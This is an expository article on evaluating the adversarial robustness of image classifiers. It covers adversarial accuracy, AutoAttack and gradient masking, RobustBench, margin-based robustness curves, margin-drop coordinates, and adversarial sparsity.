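# Measuring Robustness Beyond Adversarial Accuracy

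## What adversarial accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly even when an attacker may alter each input within a fixed limit. Researchers use it, mostly on image classifiers, to rank defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would barely notice but that make the model give a wrong answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 3,000 papers on the subject. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a paper that proposes a defence usually reports two numbers: clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test inputs, and adversarial accuracy.

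### A yes-or-no test for each input

An image classifier f takes an image x as a list of numbers and gives each class a score. It predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of 3,072 numbers, to x. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. It usually contains every δ of size at most ε in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers).

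Two norms are the most common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 in L∞ and ε = 0.5 in L2. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the L∞ limit lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. The L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker can shift every value by about 2.3 steps or make larger changes to a few pixels. A perturbation that shifts every value by eight steps has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, so a score under one threat model can't replace a score under the other. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier researchers, who had set them low enough that the true label should stay the same.

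For an input x with true label y, the test has two possible outcomes:

A(x, y) = 1 if f(x + δ) predicts y for every allowed δ, and 0 otherwise.

Adversarial accuracy is the average of A over the test set. Since δ = 0 is among the allowed perturbations, an input that the model gets wrong without any attack also counts as a failure, so adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A score of 60% means that 60% of the inputs have no successful perturbation. The other 40% have at least one, and the score is the same whether they have one or many.

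### How attacks search for a failure

Nobody can try every allowed δ, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore run an attack, an algorithm that looks for one successful perturbation, and count the inputs on which it fails. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's scores fit the true label less well. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and the rate at which the loss would rise.

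*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). It rests on the paper's hypothesis that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so a single step should be enough. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

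Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, often from a random starting point. Because the loss surface curves, these steps find failures that a single step misses. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the perturbed image back to the nearest point inside it. The user must choose a step size and a number of steps, and a poor choice weakens the attack without any sign that it has done so. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on several well-known models and found that it tended to stall before reaching the best available result, whatever step size they tried.

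AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of an automatic PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. They differ in the loss they try to increase. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the model's scores closer to a misclassification. An input counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

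An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so any adversarial accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value. Even two respectable attacks can give considerably different results. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no successful perturbation exists, but this bound is often far below the true value, so Croce and colleagues left these methods out of their benchmark.

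### Gradient masking

Some models resist an attack because they make its gradients unusable, even though perturbations that would fool them still exist. This is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. In the simplest case, the model assigns the true class a probability very close to 1. The gradient of cross-entropy, the most common loss, then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can cause this. The predictions stay the same, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before, but it now appears robust when tested with PGD.

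Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness. The second loss in AutoAttack makes this correction automatically. It divides the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any constant multiplying the scores cancels out. The targeted version that AutoAttack runs differs slightly.

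Their results for five defences show how much adversarial accuracy depends on the attack. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm, at ε = 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy loss | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack | Figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al. 2018 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
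| Atzmon et al. 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang 2019 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao et al. 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang et al. 2020 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The last row is the most extreme case. An attack with full access to the model's gradients leaves accuracy at 89.48%, while random search, with much less information, lowers it to 35.82% by finding perturbations that the gradient attack missed. An attack that does better with less information is a standard warning sign of masking, and this sign appears in every row except the first. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

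Agreement between the attacks is evidence against masking, though weaker. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies a form of adversarial training that uses little compute, reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, and treats this as consistent with the absence of masking.

### What RobustBench standardised

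Before 2020 each paper chose its own attack and settings, and the table's last column shows the results. Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard with fixed values of ε for each dataset and AutoAttack as the common test. They run the test themselves on the submitted models. They admit only classifiers that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules tend to make attacks harder to run without removing many of the perturbations that fool the model, and no standard attack handles all such defences.

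AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, and the maintainers accept results from stronger attacks tailored to a particular model. The Xiao defence in the table prompted the warning, and when the maintainers restarted Square Attack 30 times, the defence's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has established.

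RobustBench ranks its CIFAR-10 L∞ models by the lower figure, and this determines which model comes first. The top model is a very large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. MeanSparse, in second place, adds one operation to that same network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation. Bunzel, who compares models by their AutoAttack scores, names MeanSparse the most robust. According to his survey, the list held 98 defended models for this threat model in 2026, none of them published after 2024. The list also does not include all of the best claims. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model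 that is not in the ranking, so the figure rests on their own evaluation.

An ordinary network with no defence ranks last. Its adversarial accuracy is 0.0%, although its clean accuracy, 94.78%, is higher than the winner's.

### The training methods under comparison

That bottom row represents clean-data training, a large family of methods that train without adversarial examples. The family includes every row in the following table except the last two. Most of these methods are forms of data augmentation, in which the model trains on transformed or mixed copies of the images, and the transformations are chosen without regard to the model's errors.

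| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Standard training | The original images and labels |
| Cropping | A random part of each image, padded or resized to full size |
| Cutout | Each image with a random square blanked out |
| CutMix | An image with a rectangle from a second image pasted in; the label is split between the two classes by area |
| Mixup | A weighted average of two whole images, with the same weights on their labels |
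| RICAP | Crops from four images, tiled into one; the label is split by area |
| AugMix | Several randomly distorted versions of one image, blended with the original; an extra loss term penalises predictions that differ between versions |
| Random noise | Each image plus noise from a fixed distribution, such as uniform or Gaussian |
| PGD adversarial training | Each image plus the perturbation that PGD finds against the current model |
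| TRADES | The original images, with a penalty when the prediction changes under a perturbation that an attack finds |

The two adversarial methods solve a nested problem. An inner search looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, an outer step adjusts the model to resist it, and the two steps repeat. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRADES as combining the ordinary loss on the clean image with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean and perturbed images. A weight on the divergence sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

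With a ten-step search, this protection requires about eleven gradient computations per model update, where standard training needs one. It also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 L∞ models on the leaderboard score on average 7.6 points below undefended models with the same or a closely related architecture. These drawbacks are a practical reason to ask whether the methods in the upper rows, which need less computation, provide any robustness at all, but adversarial accuracy is badly suited to answering that question.

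### Partial defences and the floor effect

Adversarial accuracy gives no credit for partially protecting an input, as Olivier and Raj (2023) show with a thought experiment in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* Suppose a defence removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every input. A strong attack will find one of those that remain, so every input fails the yes-or-no test and the defence scores 0%, the same as no defence. A second defence, which removes every successful perturbation around half of the inputs and does nothing for the rest, scores 50%. If all inputs had equally many successful perturbations to begin with, the second defence has removed only about half as many as the first.

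Adversarial accuracy arguably should ignore partial protection, because an attacker who knows the model and can follow its gradients needs only one successful perturbation, and 1% is enough for that. Olivier and Raj largely agree, and think adversarial accuracy should probably remain the primary measure for ranking strong defences. They would still count partial protection because attackers outside the laboratory may find perturbations harder to construct than researchers do on a benchmark, and because two partial defences might remove different perturbations and so work better together. The first reason is a conjecture about attackers, and the thought experiment offers no evidence for it. The second can be tested, but only with a measure that registers partial protection.

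A metric can't distinguish between models that all receive its lowest score, a problem called the floor effect. This is the normal outcome for models trained on clean data and tested at the usual perturbation limits. Every undefended or weakly defended model that Olivier and Raj tested scored 0%, and they left the column out of their tables for those models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used a combination of FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

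A weaker attack does raise near-zero scores, but it brings back the problem AutoAttack was meant to solve. If one augmented model scores 12% under FGSM and another 4%, the first may have fewer successful perturbations or just gradients that are less useful to the attack, and the scores don't show which. Olivier and Raj reject weaker attacks for this reason. Lowering ε while keeping the attack strong is sounder, but a single smaller limit is as arbitrary as the usual one, and the models' ranking may change from one limit to the next.

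The finer metrics describe the model's failures in more detail. They measure how far an input must move before the prediction changes, how many of the allowed perturbations succeed, and how often one drawn at random does. They also measure how much accuracy the model loses under changes that occur without an attacker, such as blur or fog, and how confident the model is when it is wrong.

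## Margin distributions: how far inputs lie from the decision boundary

An image's input margin is the distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently, measured in the norm of the threat model. That point lies at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. An attacker who may change the image by up to ε can overturn a correct prediction only if the margin is ε or less. Adversarial accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε.

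The requirement that the model be correct to begin with makes a difference. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define one curve for each way of counting. Their margin curve counts every input whose prediction changes within a distance ε, right or wrong. Their robustness curve, like adversarial accuracy, also treats inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack as failures. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" never changes its prediction, so it has a perfect margin curve, but its adversarial accuracy is 10% at every ε. The usual convention is to give a misclassified input a margin of 0, which leaves a single distribution to work with:

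adversarial accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with margin > ε.

The robustness curve plots this share against ε. (Göpfert and colleagues plot the error, which is one minus this share.) The curve starts at clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. The drop between two values of ε is the share of inputs whose margins lie between them, so the curve shows the whole distribution of margins, while adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255 is one point on it.

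### A worked example

In an invented example, with margins in units of 1/255, model A has a margin of 0 on half of its test inputs and 10 on the other half. Model B has a margin of 6 on every input.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Adversarial accuracy at ε = 8 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean margin | 5 | 6 |
| Median margin | 5 (midpoint of 0 and 10) | 6 |
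| Area under the curve up to ε = 8 | 4 | 6 |

Model A leads by 50 points on a benchmark at ε = 8, but model B leads by 50 points at ε = 4. Both results are correct. Which one matters depends on how large a change the attacker can make, and that can't be determined from the models.

B has the higher mean, but very different margin distributions can have the same mean. A third model with a margin of 60 on a tenth of its inputs and 0 on the rest also has a mean of 6, although it misclassifies 90% of the test set without any attack. The median is unstable for a model like A. It would be 10 if 51% of A's margins were 10, and 0 if 49% were.

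The area under the whole robustness curve equals the mean margin, because each input adds a strip as long as its margin. In practice researchers compute the area only up to some largest ε, which limits the influence of a few huge margins. This still means choosing an ε, though the choice is less drastic than scoring at a single value. B does better on all three summaries here, but only the curve shows that A is better between 6 and 10.

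### The case against a single limit

Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves in 2019 as a replacement for scores at one perturbation limit, ε. In a 2020 follow-up, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert reviewed 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation limit, five used at least two, and five examined a wide range. Three of the last five concerned randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input by majority vote. It produces a guaranteed radius for each input, so plotting a curve takes little extra work.

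The same paper proves that adding more limits doesn't fully solve the problem. For any two sets of limits with no value in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower error at every limit in one set and the second has lower error at every limit in the other. This is a worst case, though. Accuracy can only fall as ε grows, so the scores at 4/255 and 8/255 bound the accuracy at every limit between them.

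Reversals also occur in trained networks. The next table gives adversarial accuracies, calculated from the errors that Risse and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm. MMR is a regulariser, an extra loss term that enlarges margins. Its universal version enlarges them in two norms at once.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
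| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Universal MMR | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, which a stronger attack than the paper's PGD might reverse, but the differences behind its fall from first to third are much larger. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, so the accuracies themselves are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

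In the standard-training row, robust accuracy is zero at 8/255 but 40% at 1/255. The model's margins are therefore mostly short rather than absent, which the floor effect at 8/255 conceals.

A curve can also reveal that a model was fitted to the benchmark's limit. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), changed slope at about the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have pushed the boundary just past that distance but no further, though they call this only a possible sign of overfitting. Model B above is the extreme case, with perfect accuracy up to 6 and zero beyond that.

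Every curve belongs to one norm. For a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ + b and predicts from its sign, the margin is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| divided by the size of w, and only the way of measuring w depends on the norm. Changing the norm therefore multiplies every margin by the same constant and stretches the curve without altering its shape. Curved boundaries behave differently. Göpfert and colleagues placed a set of points at L2 distance 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve jumps at a single value, while the L1 and L∞ curves change in several steps, since the same points lie at various distances in those norms. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.)

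### Estimating margins with minimum-norm attacks

Computing a deep network's exact margin is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it with minimum-norm attacks. For each image, these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure and return its size, whereas a fixed-limit attack searches for any failure within ε. One run gives the whole robustness curve, because the distances can be used to count how many images have a margin above any given ε.

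Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built one such attack from the automatic PGD used in AutoAttack. It starts by guessing the distance to the boundary from the gradient at the clean image. If a step causes a misclassification, the attack shrinks the search region towards the smallest successful perturbation so far, and if the step fails, it enlarges the region. The step size changes in proportion to the size of the region. The attack otherwise works much like the original.

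Each distance is an upper bound on the true margin, because the attack has found one point that the model misclassifies and the nearest such point may well be closer. The estimated curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

This gives a rule for saving computation. If a quick attack on a new model already produces a curve below the one that a thorough attack produced for an established model, attacking the new model further can't change the conclusion that it is less robust. Scionis and colleagues show a case in which a third of the full budget was enough to reject a new model.

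An attack that works well on one model may do badly on another, so they built an ensemble from a pool of seven algorithms covering four norms. They ran each from the clean image, most of them also from five random starting points, and in versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 for each image. The estimate for an image is the smallest distance that any attack in the ensemble finds.

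They chose the allocations on 17 adversarially trained models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scored each attack by comparing the area under its curve with the area under the lowest curve the whole pool could produce. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞.

This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles. They were designed to do well on this score, whereas AutoAttack targets a single ε, so its curve had to be approximated by joining the results of ten separate runs with straight lines. At the standard perturbation limits, the results are more mixed. The ensemble's accuracy estimates were on average 1.5 points lower in L2, and so closer to the true robust accuracy, but 0.2 points higher in L∞, where it matched or improved on AutoAttack for only 5 of the 13 models. AutoAttack also needed at most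 6,691 queries per image for those L∞ results. A researcher who wants only a single score at 8/255 therefore has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. The ensembles are mainly useful for measuring accuracy at other values of ε.

The rest of the curve changes the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in L2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two in L∞. For example, at the standard L2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues scores 71.1% under AutoAttack and one by Maini and colleagues scores 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger ε, and the Maini model is slightly ahead by the area under the whole curve.

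For that last comparison, the researchers use their own index. They imagine an ideal model whose margin on each image is the largest that any of the compared models achieves, and express each real model's area as a percentage of the ideal model's. Maini's model gets 60.4% in L2 and Wang's gets 59.5%. Because the index depends on which models are compared, the researchers fixed and published their reference set.

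The same index can distinguish between models that have the same adversarial accuracy. Three of the CIFAR-10 defences have an adversarial accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 in L∞, but their areas are 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5% of the ideal. All three are adversarially trained, two of them against changes to a small number of pixels. The calculation would work just as well on models trained on clean data.

A model that ranks high in one norm doesn't necessarily rank high in the others. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest L∞ area ranks in the bottom half in the other three norms. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a model that masks its gradients would appear to have large margins on any of these curves. AutoAttack's random search guards against this, and Scionis and colleagues describe black-box attacks as a natural addition to the pool.

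### Output margins and the problem of scale

The output margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the model is right and zero at the decision boundary. It is a tempting substitute for the input margin because computing it takes one pass through the model instead of thousands.

The two are related through the gradient. If the scores changed along a straight line as the image moved, the distance to the boundary would be the current gap between the top two scores divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can close:

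input margin ≈ output margin / size of the gradient of the output margin.

The size of the gradient is its L2 norm when the input margin is an L2 distance, and the sum of its entries' absolute values when the margin is an L∞ distance. The formula is exact for a linear classifier but only a first-order estimate for a deep network, because the network's gradient changes between the input and the decision boundary.

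The formula also shows why output margins can't be compared between models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every output margin and its gradient ten times larger, but doesn't change their ratio or the model's predictions. Separately trained networks have no common scale for their scores, so the one with the larger average output margin may have the smaller input margins.

Within a single model the scale is fixed, and the output margin can sometimes substitute for an image's distance to the boundary (its input margin). If the gradient had roughly the same size at every test image, ranking images by output margin would also rank them by input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues (2024) called this property margin consistency. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restates the main theorem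 of Ngnawé and colleagues, which is that a model is margin-consistent exactly when, for every distance γ, some cut-off on the output margin separates the images whose input margin exceeds γ from the rest. In such a model, one could find the cut-off by attacking a small sample and then sort the remaining images without attacking them.

The cut-off applies only to the model it came from, so margin consistency doesn't make output margins comparable between training methods. Margin consistency may also not hold for the models of most interest here. Sabouri Rad and colleagues consider input margins useful for finding vulnerable images in robust models but of little interpretive value in models without adversarial training. They also warn that very long training can disrupt margin consistency, as the network's internal representations of a class shrink towards a single point.

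In their own work, on microscope slides of lung tumours, they measured how well the output margin agrees with the distance to the boundary in the network's internal features. The Kendall correlation, which compares how two measures order every pair of items, was 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Ignoring ties, 0.64 means that the two measures order about 82% of pairs the same way. That agreement is useful for triage, but it isn't a direct test of the property that Ngnawé and colleagues defined, because distances between internal features aren't distances between images.

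### Splitting the margin drop into parts

An attack at a fixed limit works by lowering the output margin. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks that drop into parts and uses them to tell when an attack has probably stopped too early. The paper studies vision encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and a linear classifier trained on those features produces the class scores.

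For each correctly classified image they pick the wrong class with the highest score and follow the gap between the true class and that one competitor. They record four numbers:

- M, the gap before the attack;
- L, the largest drop within ε that the gradient at the clean image predicts, which is ε times the size of the gradient;
- D₁, the drop that a single gradient step (FGSM) achieves;
- Dₖ, the largest drop found with k steps of PGD, counting the single step among the candidates.

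Dividing by L gives three quantities without a scale:

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ, margin slack | M / L | Size of the clean gap relative to the predicted drop |
| κ, one-step shortfall | (L − D₁) / L | How far the single step falls short of the prediction |
| ρ, drift | (Dₖ − D₁) / L | How much more PGD achieves than the single step |

The gap that remains after the attack is M − Dₖ. Divided by L, it is

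m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

because κ − 1 equals −D₁/L, and subtracting ρ replaces D₁ with Dₖ. The image survives if m is above zero. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes M, L, D₁ and Dₖ by the same factor and leaves every term as it was, which removes the scale problem.

Margin slack, λ, is the familiar first-order estimate of the input margin divided by ε, because L is ε times the size of the gradient. When λ is 3, the estimated boundary is 3ε from the input, or three times the attacker's limit.

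As a made-up example, suppose M = 6, L = 4, D₁ = 3 and D₁₀ = 5. Then λ = 1.5, κ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, so m = 0.25 and a ten-step PGD attack fails. If 200 steps raise the drop to 6.4, drift becomes 0.85, m becomes −0.1 and the attack succeeds. Slack and shortfall are the same in both runs because neither depends on the number of steps.

Huang and colleagues applied this to 42 encoders, using 994 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and an L2 limit of 0.25. They chose this limit, a twelfth of the one Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet, so that the encoders would not all score near zero. They ran PGD first with 10 steps and then with 200, and each time measured survival, the share of correctly classified images on which the true class still scored higher than the chosen competitor.

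The ViT-B/16 encoder fell from 60.1% under the shorter attack to 8.4% under the longer one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. The encoders were the same in both runs, so the 60.1% figure mainly reflected the shorter attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

Survival after 10 steps had a Spearman correlation of −0.006 with the later fall, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely. For median drift after 10 steps, the correlation was +0.811, though a good part of that came from the choice of divisor. The extra drop that PGD achieves correlated at +0.580 in raw scores and at +0.488 when divided by the clean gap.

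Drift works better because it shows whether the attack was still making progress. If ten steps get much further than one, the scores curve in ways the first gradient didn't predict, and more steps will probably get further still. The remaining gap alone can't show this, because shortfall and drift enter it with opposite signs and can cancel. For example, an image with κ = ρ = 0 and an image with κ = ρ = 0.5 have the same m if their slack is equal. Among images compared within one encoder, with similar slack and a similar difference between drift and shortfall, 91.7% of those with low drift and shortfall survived 200 steps, compared with only 33.3% of those where both were high.

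The correlation held up in a separate set of 11 encoders (+0.882) and in the L∞ norm (+0.819). Many of the encoders belong to the same families, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated encoders. Resampling whole families gave a 95% interval from +0.423 to +0.945, which is still well above zero.

Drift can help a laboratory decide which encoders to retest with the 200-step attack. The 10-step runs took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole set, and the 200-step runs took 41.03. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. If a laboratory could retest only 11, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing those with the highest survival would find 5. The longer attack is still necessary because drift doesn't estimate the final accuracy.

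### What margins show about training methods

If larger margins mean more robustness, it is natural to train for them directly. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, analysed the components of two methods that do this. The simpler one, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the input margin with the first-order formula and penalises every image whose estimate is below a target. Its updates use no adversarial examples, so it counts as clean-data training.

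The more complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses the attack FAB to find a nearby point on a slightly smoothed version of the boundary. DyART then adjusts the weights so that the boundary at that point moves away from the image. It ignores misclassified images and penalises the smallest margins most heavily, because widening one image's margin can narrow another's.

Brooks and colleagues started from the simple method and added parts of DyART. They trained a VGG-16 network, a fairly small convolutional model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it against perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ norm. For each method, the table shows the version that did best against automatic PGD with cross-entropy loss. All figures are percentages.

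| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin method | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With a period of standard training first | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| The same, with a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| Simple method with FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and a smoothed boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
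| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Only DyART has any real accuracy under AutoAttack, and it loses more than 16 points of clean accuracy. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every variant of the simple method is more robust than standard training. The last column doesn't support that conclusion at 8/255, where AutoAttack succeeds on almost every image.

The scale problem probably explains this. To save computation, the simple method treats the size of the gradient as a constant when it updates the weights. Each update therefore pushes up the output margin without accounting for changes in the gradient, and the network can achieve this by making all its scores larger without moving the boundary. That would cause gradient masking, which weakens the attack in the middle column but not the full AutoAttack. The table isn't enough to confirm this explanation, but it is compatible with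 what Brooks and colleagues suspect, which is that DyART does better because it calculates more accurately how the margin depends on the weights.

The simple method may have increased margins even though its robust accuracy was 0%. If it had raised typical margins from 1/255 to 5/255, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 would still be 0%. A minimum-norm attack on the same networks would show whether the margins grew.

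The margin-drop terms can show which part of the gap a training method changes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders with each of two penalties, using a 10-step attack during training. One penalty makes the scores behave more linearly around each image. The other lowers drift while discouraging any loss of slack or shortfall. On Swin-B, the linearity penalty reduced median drift by 1.015 but also cut slack by 0.601. Survival after 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points, evidently because the smoother model's boundary had also moved closer to the images. The second penalty reduced drift by only 0.541 but left slack unchanged, and survival rose by 25.7 points. On ViT-B/16 the difference was smaller, with survival rising by 27.9 points under the linearity penalty and 33.3 under the second.

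Encoders built for robustness from the start differ from standard encoders mainly in having more slack. Huang and colleagues compared four of them with standard encoders of the same architecture. Median slack was higher by between 4.27 and 39.18, while drift changed by less than 1, and survival did not fall for any of the four between 10 and 200 steps. At ε = 0.25, the smallest gain in slack equals an L2 distance of about 1.07, and the largest would equal almost 10. A straight-line estimate from the clean image is hardly reliable over a distance that large, so it is safer to conclude that margins grew than to say by how much.

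*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence on adversarial training. An adversarial example within ε has only just crossed the boundary, so its output margin for the new class is small. The paper's detector therefore rejects any input whose output margin is small compared with the change that a perturbation of size ε could cause. It also rejects unaltered images near the boundary, so its false alarm rate reflects how many clean images have short margins.

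On a standard CIFAR-10 network with an L2 limit of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. On a network adversarially trained at the same limit, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks. Adversarial training evidently left many images farther from the boundary, at least by the detector's estimate.

Zhang and colleagues describe training on images with Gaussian noise as another way to enlarge margins. They report that noise training (with a standard deviation of 0.25) improved the detection rate of a competing detector based on randomized smoothing. That detector adds Gaussian noise to its inputs, so a network trained on such noise should suit it better whether or not the margins have grown.

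## Adversarial sparsity: how hard successful perturbations are to find

An image's margin is the distance to the nearest failure, but it doesn't measure how much of the attacker's allowed region leads to failure. Two images can have the same margin even if one fails under a small share of the allowed perturbations and the other under a large share. Olivier and Raj introduced adversarial sparsity at ICML 2023 to capture this difference. It measures how large a region around a random perturbation must grow before it contains a successful one. High sparsity means that successful perturbations are hard to find from a random starting point.

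### The definition in two norms

In the L2 version, the candidates are all perturbations of length ε, which form a sphere around the image. For a random direction u, the sparsity is the angle between u and the nearest successful perturbation on the sphere. The image's L2 sparsity is the average of this angle over all directions, measured in radians from 0 to π.

The L∞ version replaces the sphere with a cube, because the attacker may move each of the n input values up or down by up to ε. The definition uses only the cube's corners, where every value moves by exactly +ε or −ε. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so the cube has 2^3072 corners. The procedure starts from a random corner u and frees the coordinates one at a time in a random order. The attacker chooses the sign of each freed coordinate, and the rest keep their signs from u. The L∞ sparsity is the number of coordinates that must be free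 before the attacker can succeed, averaged over random corners and orders. It ranges from 0 to n.

For example, suppose that n = 3 and (+, +, −) is the only successful corner. If the random corner is (+, −, −), only the second coordinate has the wrong sign. The attacker succeeds as soon as that coordinate is free. It is equally likely to come first, second or third in the order, so the average for this corner is 2.

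### How the search works

To estimate the L2 version for one image, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, and set a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of π on the angle.
2. Run PGD with the perturbation confined to directions within an angle α of u, where α is halfway between the two bounds.
3. If PGD finds a misclassification, make α the new upper bound. If it doesn't, make α the new lower bound.
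4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times and record the final angle.
5. Do the same for 100 random directions and average the results.

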